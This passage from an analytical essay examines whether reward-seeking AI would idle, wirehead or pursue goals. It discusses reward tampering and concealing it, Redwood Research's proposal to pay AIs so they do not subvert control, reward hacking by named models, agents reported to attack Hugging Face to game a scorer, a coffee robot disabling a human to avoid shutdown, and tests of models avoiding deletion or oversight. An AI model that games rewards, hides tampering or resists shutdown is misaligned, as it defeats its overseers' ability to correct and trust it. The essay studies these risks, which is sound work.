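Patience also affects when the AI stops. If it doesn't discount future reward, each tenfold cut in risk makes the button ten times as valuable, so it always has a reason to reduce the risk further. With a discount factor of 0.99, removing the last 0.1% of risk would raise the button's value only from 91 to 100, and the AI would work for at most eight periods without reward to achieve that.

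However, the calculation assumes that the AI has to go without reward while it works. A rat has to leave the lever to do anything else, but a program that has fixed its own reward at the maximum could keep collecting it during the five periods. Working is then worth 9.6 units even with a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 9.2 for doing nothing. So impatience keeps an AI idle only if it has to give up some reward now to protect its reward later.

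An AI could protect its edited score by harmless means. If the developers will restore the scoring file when the chemistry stops, the easiest way may be to carry on with the chemistry. Developers have no use for an AI that edits its score and then does nothing, so they would switch it off and try another design. The systems that stay in use would tend to be those that aren't inclined to tamper, haven't found a way to, or hide their tampering well.

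Cohen and colleagues are concerned about an AI powerful enough to stop its developers from interfering at all. The button calculation shows that a patient reward-seeker has a reason to keep its reward safe, but what it would do to protect it depends on its abilities and on what else would work. The calculation therefore doesn't support the conclusion of an article in The Decoder about their argument, which is that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival.

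### Agents that want only enough

An AI that wanted only *enough* reward might be more likely to stop, depending on what wanting enough means. Economists use the term "satisficing" for settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, and an agent can do this in more than one way.

Suppose the AI accepts any plan with an expected total of at least 90 units. Pressing the button now is worth 100 and working first is worth 951, so it would accept either plan. Now suppose the AI wants only 100 units, but wants the best possible chance of getting them. If it presses now, it has to avoid losing the button 99 times in a row, and its chance is about 37%. If it works first, its chance rises to about 86%. So even though it wants a limited amount, it has a good reason to work first, because it can always be more certain of getting that amount.

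To be sure of getting an idle AI, then, we would also have to make it dislike effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even this wouldn't be reliable. A very lazy person might still make an effort if they saw a reasonable chance of creating a servant to do all their work forever. Similarly, the laboratory AI might face a choice between working on a catalyst for 40 hours and spending two hours writing a program to do it. A lazy AI would write the program, which would have no reason to be lazy itself.

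Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish being lazy from being easily satisfied. People who say they have no great ambitions might still ask a reliable genie to wipe out malaria, because asking takes so little effort. Likewise, a more capable AI can do more with the same effort, so a fixed dislike of effort restrains it less.

They accept that developers could train a language model to act lazily, and even to turn down some offers of a hard-working servant. But they predict that the laziness would be superficial and wouldn't last in an AI that people also pushed to cure cancer. They think planning is simpler and more stable when an AI steers the world in some direction than when it must steer only a little and never build anything that would steer harder. They also doubt that companies would pay for a lazy AI when a tenacious one makes more money.

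The argument about the servant is a convincing reason not to rely on a dislike of work alone. It doesn't depend on a theory of training, only on the AI being capable enough to build the servant. Lazy people rarely build servants, but few of them could. The prediction about surface patches is harder to assess, because it is based on Yudkowsky and Soares's reading of past research and not on an experiment with lazy AIs. A developer could also train an AI to care about the work of any helpers it creates, though that disposition too would have to survive further training.

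### Giving an AI its reward for free

If an AI would stop misbehaving once it had its reward, developers could give it the reward. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a careful version of this. Some unintended preferences, such as wanting a grader to assign a high score, take almost no resources to satisfy. The paper compares them with hunger. A good person can be motivated by hunger, even though it isn't a noble motive, and almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

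Developers would first find out what the AI wants by giving it real choices. Of the things that are easy to provide, they would identify the one it wants most, then look for a benefit it likes about as much as a 99% chance of getting that thing. They would give the AI this benefit after every task unless they had caught it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. If the AI wants its training to reinforce its behaviour, they could calculate a training update with the maximum reward and leave the model that people use unchanged.

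Suppose the AI most wants a reward of 1, which it gets if it successfully subverts the developers. It gets 0 if they catch it, and 0.6 on average for honest work. Subverting them then gives it more reward on average than honest work if its chance of success is above 60%. If the developers promise to give it 0.99 after every task, and it is certain they will, that threshold rises to 99%. If it is only 80% sure they will keep their promise, the threshold drops to about 79%.

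Bach expects an AI that gets reward without working for it to do nothing. Redwood Research hopes such an AI will do better work, at least if it also has some wish to help, and compares it with a dog. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls all the food, but if it is out of the trainer's sight or has found a spilled bag of food, it is less helpful than a dog that has already eaten. Much of the work people want AI to do, such as safety research, is hard to check. An AI anxious to score well might produce something that only looks good, but it could concentrate on the problem if it already had its score.

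This might fail for several reasons, most of which Redwood Research discusses itself:

- *The AI may not reveal what it wants.* When Redwood Research tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.
- *It may have ambitious goals as well.* If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is cheap to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, paying it may leave the ambitious part in control, although it would still have its payments to lose.
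- *It may not believe the developers.* They can put false beliefs into an AI, so it has good reason to doubt their promises.
- *It may try less hard.* An AI that was working for the score might give up after its code failed the tests for the tenth time.
- *It may become too powerful.* Redwood Research doesn't expect payments to satisfy an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity and is sure it could take control.

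Redwood Research thinks a little extra training might restore the lost effort. But the training could also make the AI care about success so much that the reward no longer satisfies it. This would be a serious problem, because the developers want an AI that is content with its reward and still tries hard.

In theory, an AI that wanted only reward would work just as hard for the bonus after being rewarded, since it would have nothing else to do with its time. Redwood Research therefore thinks that a sharp drop in effort would be evidence that the AI wasn't pursuing reward deliberately enough to rebel competently.

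### Models that pursue the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. In one well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Similarly, a model rewarded for writing code that passes tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass.

Language models now do this too. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet became known for gaming the tasks people gave them. In 2026, METR found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also pursued the score at the expense of the task. METR doesn't consider its measurements of that model's time horizon robust. Such measurements depend on whether a task counts as completed when the model cheated. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also seemed mainly focused on how they would be scored.

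A model that rewrites its tests is doing what Bach predicted, on a small scale: it has found something easier than the task. But there are at least three explanations for this. The model may want the score, it may have a habit that training strengthened, or it may have a mistaken idea of what the developers intended. Researchers could tell these apart by changing the situation, as with the guaranteed score of 100 in the laboratory:

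| What researchers change | If the model wants the score | If cheating is a habit | If the model misunderstands the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| They guarantee it the top score in advance | It stops cheating | It goes on cheating | It goes on cheating |
| They block its usual trick but leave another way to cheat | It looks for the other way | It repeats the trick or works honestly | It may look for the other way |
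| They explain that the trick doesn't count as success | It cheats if it expects to get away with it | It often cheats anyway | It stops cheating |

Redwood Research sees various signs that existing models seek reward or something like it, but it also thinks some reward hacking is probably "hardwired" and some comes from false beliefs that models acquired in training. Guaranteed reward would not remove either kind of reward hacking.

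The agents in the Hugging Face attack had to get past one barrier after another, which is hard to explain as a single habit. But this doesn't show that they wanted reward for its own sake. They were taking a test, and finding out how the scorer works is an obvious way to do well on one. Evaluations also don't normally train the model, so there may have been no reward signal for them to seek. Their behaviour fits a learned goal of doing well by whatever measure is in use, which they may have pursued because training had often rewarded it.

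So the evidence shows more than simple habits, at least in the most capable agents, but it doesn't establish a desire for reward.

There is even less evidence that an AI would settle for an easy hack and then do nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great trouble over a scoring program. Most known cases of reward hacking are harmless, and developers can usually correct the objective afterwards, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that we shouldn't expect this to last. They set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment will tend to cause a catastrophe. If they are right, today's hacks are mostly harmless because today's AIs have limited abilities, not because an AI stops pursuing goals once it has a high score.

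## Whether conclusions about humans apply to AI

Most people say they would refuse the experience machine, and it is tempting to expect a capable AI to turn down an easy reward in the same way. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Capable humans don't settle for pleasure. They pursue goals.
2. Advanced AI will be capable.
3. So advanced AI won't settle for pleasure either. It will pursue goals.

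Other facts about capable humans fit the same argument equally well:

| What capable humans do | What the same reasoning predicts |
|---|---|
| They seek pleasure, and some give up nearly everything else for a drug | AI will wirehead |
| Most of them wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it | AI won't seize power |
| They sleep for about a third of their lives | AI will sleep for about a third of the time |

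The prediction about wireheading contradicts the original conclusion, and the one about sleep is absurd. So capability can't explain all of these habits.

Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He adds that very few people seek power over the whole world, partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

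Thorstad uses the comparison to show that an agent can find something useful and still not pursue it. One human example is enough to show this, but it doesn't show that an AI would not rob the bank, because Thorstad's scruples stop him and an AI might not have them.

### A test for the inference

A human pattern carries over to an AI only if whatever explains it in humans is also present in the AI. For example, people climb slowly near the top of a high mountain because the slope is steep and the air is thin. The slope also slows cars. Thin air weakens a petrol engine, which needs oxygen to burn its fuel, but not an electric motor. Someone who had only watched people climb could predict much about both kinds of car, but only if they knew why people slow down.

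If an AI lacks whatever causes a behavior in humans, it might still behave that way for another reason. But the evidence about humans then gives us no grounds to expect it.

One cause of goal-pursuit is the structure of tasks. Nobody can test a catalyst without a reactor, so a human chemist and the laboratory AI both have to get one. This cause applies to any agent that wants a catalyst and can't have one immediately. However, it explains only intermediate goals, not why Kate, the surgeon, wants her patients to recover.

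People also rely on subgoals and settled plans because they can't think through every possibility, and even a very fast AI can't either. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. So an AI will need shortcuts too, but not always the same ones as people. A person may stick to a plan for a month because reviewing it takes a day, while an AI that can review it in a second could do so every morning.

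Frankfurt's argument that people need final ends, by contrast, depends on boredom, which there is no obvious reason to expect in an AI. A language model does nothing between inputs, so it has no empty time to fill. Developers could build in something with a similar effect, such as a penalty for repeating the same action. But then we would predict the AI's behaviour from the penalty, and what we know about bored humans would add very little.

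Evolved drives and learned culture are harder to judge. But the test would be unnecessary if intelligence by itself produced particular goals, because any sufficiently intelligent AI would then have them.

### Does intelligence bring its own goals?

Bostrom denies this. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence places almost no limits on an agent's final goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out means to ends, so an agent could use it for almost any purpose. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

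*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. If the thesis is true, it shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal. To find out which goals are likely, we still have to look at how developers make AI systems.

Bostrom also warns against reading human motives into machines. He thinks that even two people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds, and that their brains were nearly identical. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have treated her attractiveness as a fact about her, without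 considering whether an alien would perceive it. Someone who expects every capable agent to find idleness dull and achievement satisfying may be making the same mistake.

The alien would at least have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom describes one way an AI could inherit human motives: engineers could make a detailed digital copy of a human brain. A good enough copy would pass the test because it would include whatever causes the behaviour. But he warns that the copying process or later improvements could easily corrupt the goals.

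### Could a superintelligence think better of its goals?

People sometimes reflect on their goals and decide that they aren't worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this is a problem for the usual argument that AI threatens humanity. They say the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control is about *general* intelligence, which covers all our mental abilities, while the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. An AI with general intelligence could also reason about ethics and ask whether its goals were any good.

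Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. On the usual story, it will realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could improve its chances by killing everyone. They ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone would be bad.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could consider this thought and reject it. If the AI's only standard is how many games it wins, killing people is not bad by that standard, provided the AI wins just as many games. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström accepts that the question is less settled if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals.

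Like Bostrom, he expects an AI to keep its final goal in most cases, because it would judge any new goal by its present one. An AI that wants paperclips would switch to preserving ecosystems only if that led to more paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to smash it unless it switched, and promise to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it did.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that changed its goal for this reason would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. But this makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser won't change its goal for this reason, so it doesn't help us predict whether the AI that developers build will have such rigid goals.

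Humans mostly don't keep their final goals fixed. Häggström suggests that people try out different goals because they can't see clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. If he is right, this flexibility might carry over to some AI, because a neural network can also lack a clear view of its own goals.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates understanding morality from caring about it. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers and have no wish to act on them. Moral internalists think that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, 41% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung points out that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalists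 would conclude that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, but that wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

Dung still has to explain why humans revise their final goals if a superintelligence would not. He suggests that we could count only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as human final goals, since people don't revise them. This seems too narrow, because Kate's devotion to her husband would then never have been a final goal. More convincingly, he suggests that goals and ability may be independent in AI even if they aren't in humans, because developers can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any reward, even the score in a video game.

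Dung leaves open whether this would hold for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. He also assumes that the reward function determines the system's goal, which Turner would dispute.

### Goals that are too complicated to program

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks an AI with complex goals would have to reason about them, as humans do. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program, because it leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its final goal is.

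This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. An agent can learn which instrumental goals to have by checking whether they serve its final goal. But if it corrects its final goal against some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it changes its final goal without such a standard, the change is arbitrary, and the agent hasn't learned anything.

Petersen responds that people often start with a vague end and make it more specific. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value warmth and good cheer over money. Even if we say that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better means, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a new end. The standard for making an end more specific is coherence, or how well the agent's beliefs and aims fit together. A goal that both requires and forbids tiny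 paperclips fails this standard, as does a goal of making paperclips from a material that doesn't exist.

If an AI learns its goals in this way, ethical considerations could influence what it ends up wanting. Petersen accepts that coherence may not be enough, since a perfectly coherent tyrant could want to cause as much suffering as possible. He argues that a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs that, together with coherence, would lead it to behave ethically.

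Petersen starts with how an agent relates to its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But when Tuesday comes, she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she seems less like someone with one strange but consistent goal than like someone who changes her goals twice a week.

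He is probably right that a useful AI will have to fill in the details of its goals. The laboratory AI, for example, has to decide whether a "cheaper" catalyst means one that costs less to buy or less over its lifetime. But it could settle this without asking whether catalysts are worth having. The argument also doesn't apply to goals that are easy to specify. An AI whose only goal was a high number in the score file would have much less to work out.

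### Goals without pleasure

Human goals and human feelings are so closely connected that it is hard to imagine having one without the other. The philosopher David Chalmers invented a creature that helps to separate them. His Vulcans, named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*, are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering, or any other positive or negative emotion. (Spock, the best-known Vulcan in the series, does have some feelings.)

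Chalmers uses Vulcans to ask who matters morally. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one just to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies agrees in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, but thinks this doesn't show that a Vulcan's own welfare is at stake, since destroying a rainforest for convenience would also be monstrous.

Smithies also shows how easily we can imagine Vulcans wrongly, by ruling out only bodily pleasures. A motorcyclist whose anaesthetic stops him feeling any sensations can still be pleased that he survived his crash. A true Vulcan couldn't be pleased about anything or have any *feeling* of desire.

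Smithies describes another creature, the Blob, which drifts along the bottom of the ocean. It is conscious, and when it sees something red it may think "That is red". But it can't move itself, and it is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. The Blob shows that consciousness and thought aren't enough for an agent to have goals. Any agent with goals, including a Vulcan, would also need something that makes it favour one outcome over another.

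An agent can rank outcomes without feeling anything. A chess program scores positions and chooses moves that lead to higher scores. A Vulcan chemist could rank catalysts by cost in much the same way, and order materials, run tests and change her plans when a test failed. She would be pursuing a goal even in the stronger sense that requires representing the outcome. Anyone who thinks she doesn't really *want* a catalyst must be using "want" for something that involves feeling.

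Pleasure may well help humans form and keep goals. Kate probably wouldn't have come to love surgery if she had hated every day of medical school. But an AI could acquire goals another way.

If AI resembles Vulcans, how humans choose between pleasure and their goals also matters less. A Vulcan would probably refuse an experience machine that offered only pleasure, because it could give her nothing she wanted. We could not infer from her refusal how she would weigh pleasure against reality if she could feel pleasure.

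### What an agent loses by giving up a goal

Giving up a goal can make a person's life worse. Southan, who argued that dropping a goal need not be irrational, uses this to distinguish humans from some AIs. He imagines the last human on Earth giving up her goal of keeping her values consistent. On his view, she hasn't failed to take the means to any goal she still has. But if having consistent values was good for her, she has made a mistake about her own welfare. An AI that has no well-being can't make that kind of mistake.

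Much of what humans gain from goals is well-being. Frankfurt's bored person needs final ends because life is bad without them. Railton's sophisticated hedonist learns to care about his friends because it makes him happier. If the laboratory AI has no well-being, it can't gain any by caring about accurate records or lose any by ceasing to care.

The means-end argument for keeping goals may still apply to an AI, whether or not its life can go better or worse. If the AI has the goal of finding a catalyst, dropping that goal would make it less likely that one is found.

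Some AI may also have well-being, though philosophers disagree about what this would take. Smithies thinks the AI would have to be able to feel positively or negatively about things, while Chalmers thinks consciousness alone would be enough. Even then, well-being can give an agent a reason to drop a goal as well as to keep it. For example, a man who has spent 20 years failing to become a novelist might be happier if he stopped trying.

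### Do drives have to evolve?

Many human goals probably exist because they helped our ancestors survive and have children. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI won't want to dominate us, because it hasn't been through natural selection. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males fight over mates.

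The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in an online debate that the desire to survive doesn't have to come from evolution, because it can be useful for almost any task. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch it off first, but it can press a button to disable the human. Its best strategy then includes pressing the button, even though it has no built-in hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

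LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards. Zador thought that disabling humans would rarely be the best plan in reality, because humans would retaliate. Russell replied that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and cited Facebook, which used to maximise clicks. LeCun saw this as evidence that people correct such mistakes.

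Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the human has a 5% chance of switching it off. Leaving the human alone is worth 0.95 and pressing the button that disables the human is worth 1, so the robot presses it. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.1 for disabling anyone, pressing the button is worth 0.9, and the robot leaves the human alone. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 20%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.8, and the robot presses the button despite the penalty. So a safeguard like LeCun's can work, but the designer has to make it strong enough for situations that may not have come up yet.

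Russell seems right that, in some situations, an AI would protect itself just because doing so is useful. But it wouldn't necessarily do so as persistently as an animal does. People fear death even when they have nothing left to finish, probably because of how we evolved, whereas the coffee robot has no reason to survive once its task is done. LeCun also cited orangutans, which don't try to dominate each other much, as evidence that useful subgoals are weak motives. This is less convincing, because orangutans live alone and find their own fruit, so they may have little to gain from power over others.

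Heylighen adds that AI does face a kind of selection, but for being useful to people. He thinks this makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users, which is almost the opposite of a drive to dominate. He also says that an AI whose power supply failed would just stop, without trying to restore it. That is plausible for a model answering questions, but less clear for an agent in the middle of a month-long project, if it expected the power cut and could prevent it. Noticing that the project couldn't continue without power would give the agent a reason to act, even if it didn't fear being off.

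### What AI might learn from human writing

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. Today's language models learn from billions of documents written by humans, which gives us more reason to expect their values to resemble ours in some ways. People can learn a love of football or a belief in hard work from others, and much of that culture is in writing.

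Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. These models learn which continuations of a text are plausible, and what people find plausible depends on their values as well as their knowledge. If someone asks a model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it is much more likely to write "morally wrong" than "a type of motor sport". Similarly, a model that designs a paperclip factory won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if it has learned a technique that could use it as one.

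In a small test, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, answering that this would cause unnecessary harm. Its answer reflected other values even though he had given it a single goal.

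This is good evidence that the model had learned what people consider acceptable. Given Dung's distinction, it is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it controlled a laboratory. The distinction is less sharp for a language model than for a human hypocrite, since the same learned patterns produce both the model's moral opinions and its plans. But developers then train these models to complete tasks, and that training can reward behavior that the documents condemn. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had presumably learned from plenty of text that condemned hacking.

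Heylighen also overstates his case when he puts the chance that a model would suggest human flesh at zero. People write about murderers, fraudsters and tyrants, and a model has to learn how such people think to continue a crime novel. He argues more broadly that an intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant from an impossible number of options. That seems right, but those values don't have to be human. A chess program ignores most bad moves without having any human values. So even if language models absorb human values, the orthogonality thesis could still be true of AI in general.

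By this test, learned culture is at least partly present in language models. A model that has read thousands of accounts of people giving up comfort for their work may prefer work to comfort when someone asks it to choose, even if it has never been bored and feels no pleasure. It has also read about gluttons, addicts and people who enjoyed retiring early. Which of these people it resembles will depend on what was common in the text, how its developers trained it afterwards and its role in the conversation.

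Writing is also a biased record of what people do. More people recommend perseverance than practise it, and people rarely write about evenings spent watching television. A model could therefore value achievement over pleasure more consistently than most humans do, because it learned from their writing. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on a full set of text and the other on the same text without stories or arguments about choosing achievement over pleasure. If only the model trained on the full set preferred hard projects to easy rewards, its preference would have come from human culture.

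## What language models choose when offered pleasure or pain

Several groups of researchers have offered language models a choice between a goal and a feeling. The feeling is usually only described, like the bliss in the experience machine surveys, and a model may not be able to feel anything. But its choices at least show whether the promise of pleasure will make it give up a goal its user set.

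### Points against pain and pleasure

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work by adapting a method from animal research. If a lizard tolerates an uncomfortable temperature for tastier food, but only up to a point, that is some evidence that it weighs one feeling against another. People make similar trade-offs, for example between cold and money.

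In the game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The stated goal is to maximise points, so it should pick 3. In one version, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". In another, picking 2 brings a momentary feeling of pleasure. The model can avoid the pain or get the pleasure by picking 2 and giving up one point. The researchers gave the strength of the feeling as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" up to "excruciating" pain or "exhilarating" pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt included no feelings, all nine models picked 3 every time.

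A model that weighs the feeling against the points should keep all three points when the feeling is weak and give one up when it is strong. Four of the nine models did this in at least one version.

| Model | When 3 brings pain | When 2 brings pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Gives up a point if the pain is strong enough | Gives up a point if the pleasure is strong enough |
| GPT-4o | The same, but clearly only with numbers | The same |
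| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same | Keeps the points at every strength |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoids even weak pain | Gives up a point for strong pleasure, but clearly only with words |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Avoid even the weakest pain | Keep the points at every strength |

Seven of the nine models were more willing to give up points to avoid pain than to get pleasure. Only Command R+ consistently showed the opposite pattern.

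Some of the answers were odd. Command R+ gave up a point to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and one refusal mentioned a concern about endorsing addictive substances.

Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness made some models avoid any mention of pain, and that training for helpfulness made others stick to the user's goal. If so, much of the table reflects what developers rewarded. They conclude that some models have a detailed representation of how strongly pleasure and pain motivate, but leave open whether that representation motivates the models themselves.

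The game also has weaknesses as a test of goals. The researchers varied the feeling but always set it against a single point, which the model could do nothing with. The prompt also states the goal and then continues "However, if you select 2, you will receive" pleasure. A model might take this as a hint that the user considers the pleasure relevant, and pick 2 because it thinks the user wants it to.

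### The same pleasure in numbers and in words

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave the game to a small Google model, gemma-2-9b-it, and then looked inside it. These are its choices, leaving out a few unclear answers:

| What the prompt added | Picked 1 | Picked 2 | Picked 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain, as a number | 4 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain, in words | 4 | 393 | 2 |
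| Pleasure, as a number | 7 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure, in words | 2 | 1 | 397 |

The model almost always avoided pain, however mild. Its response to pleasure depended on how the prompt described the intensity. When the prompt used a number, the model picked 3 only four times, so it must nearly always have given up a point even for pleasure of 1 out of 10. When the prompt used words, it gave up a point for pleasure only once in 400 answers, although the descriptions included "extremely intense" and "exhilarating". Nobody who cared about pleasure would give up a point for the faintest kind but refuse to give one up for the strongest.

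The researchers could tell perfectly from the model's activations whether a prompt was about pain or pleasure, starting in the earliest layers. This isn't surprising, since the prompt contains the word. To test whether the model used this information, they tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. Their pattern was the average difference between the activations for pleasure prompts and those for pain prompts.

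Before steering, the model's average scores for the two digits implied about a 78% chance of picking 2 rather than 3. The strongest push towards pleasure at one late site raised this to about 90%, and the strongest push towards pain lowered it to about 42%. An equally strong push along a direction that controls the digits directly moved it to practically 100% or 0%. So the pattern had only a little influence, and only when the push was very large.

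It is also hard to say what pattern to expect. In this game, pain and pleasure are both reasons to pick 2, so a model that understood the prompt better wouldn't necessarily move towards 2 for one and towards 3 for the other.

### Threats and rewards meant for an AI

Pain and pleasure may be the wrong things to offer a language model. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with five penalties that might matter to an AI: less computing power, restricted abilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. They replaced pleasure with free time for the model to use as it pleased. They tested eight models on each of the five penalties and the one reward, for a total of 48 combinations.

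The strength of the threat or reward had a statistically significant effect in 23 combinations. The model's choices changed in an orderly way, either gradually or with one clear switch, in only five. Four of these involved deletion or reduced computing power. The fifth, and the only gradual change, was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted abilities. However, the prompt for that case described the ends of the scale as amounts of *shutdown*, so it is unclear what the model was responding to.

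None of the five involved free time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choice however much free time the prompt offered. Mikaelson and colleagues classify this as no trade-off and see the rarity of orderly trade-offs as evidence against unified preferences. That inference seems hasty, because a chemist who would never leave an experiment for a coffee break, however long, has a consistent preference. The classification is better evidence that models rarely weigh these things against points than that they have no stable ranking.

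A model might also avoid shutdown only because it couldn't earn more points afterwards, although the original prompts never promised later rounds. To test this, the researchers told the models that the current round was the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its choices, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, which concern for future points doesn't explain. GPT-5's response to restricted abilities stopped being statistically significant, but this test had only a fifth as many answers, and the estimated effect shrank only from 0.20 to 0.16.

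### What models say they like

People sometimes say they value one thing and choose another, and the same could be true of models. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their choices. They asked several Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each one explore a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and insulting criticism. After the models had explored freely, the researchers added costs and rewards to see whether each model would still choose the room with its favourite topics.

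Stated preferences generally matched behaviour, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. This makes it less likely that the stated preferences were random. But a model that had learned to play a character who loves philosophy would both say it loves philosophy and go to the philosophy room. In a second experiment, models changed their answers to a wellbeing questionnaire when the researchers altered the prompts without changing the prompts' meaning.

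Ren and colleagues (2026), at the Center for AI Safety, studied what they call functional pleasure and pain on a much larger scale. As Williams (2026) describes in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers showed a model two transcripts, such as a creative collaboration and an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules, each formatted as if the model had taken part. They then asked the model which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They collected such comparisons from 56 models, and some of the comparisons were about images and audio clips.

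From many such answers, the researchers estimated a utility for each experience. They assumed that a model's valuation of experience $A$ varies around an average $\mu_A$ with a spread of $\sigma_A$. If the valuations vary independently and follow normal distributions, the chance that the model prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

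where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the collaboration has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6, and the trick has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.8. The fraction is then 1, and the model should prefer the collaboration about 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted 84.6% of the models' preferences. Ren and colleagues also trained probes, simple predictors that read a model's activations, to estimate the utilities in twelve open models. The probes' estimates predicted 82.9% of preferences. The researchers take this to show that the utilities aren't just a feature of the output text. But a model computes its answers from its activations, so we would expect the activations to contain information about the answers even if the model were playing a role.

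Larger, more capable models ranked experiences more coherently, and their rankings more closely matched the happiness ratings they gave on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, so each accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The trend with size could mean that preferences develop as models become more capable, or equally that larger models are better at staying in character. No assigned goal was at stake in these comparisons, so they don't show what a model would sacrifice for a pleasant experience.

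### A feeling that leaves no trace in the text

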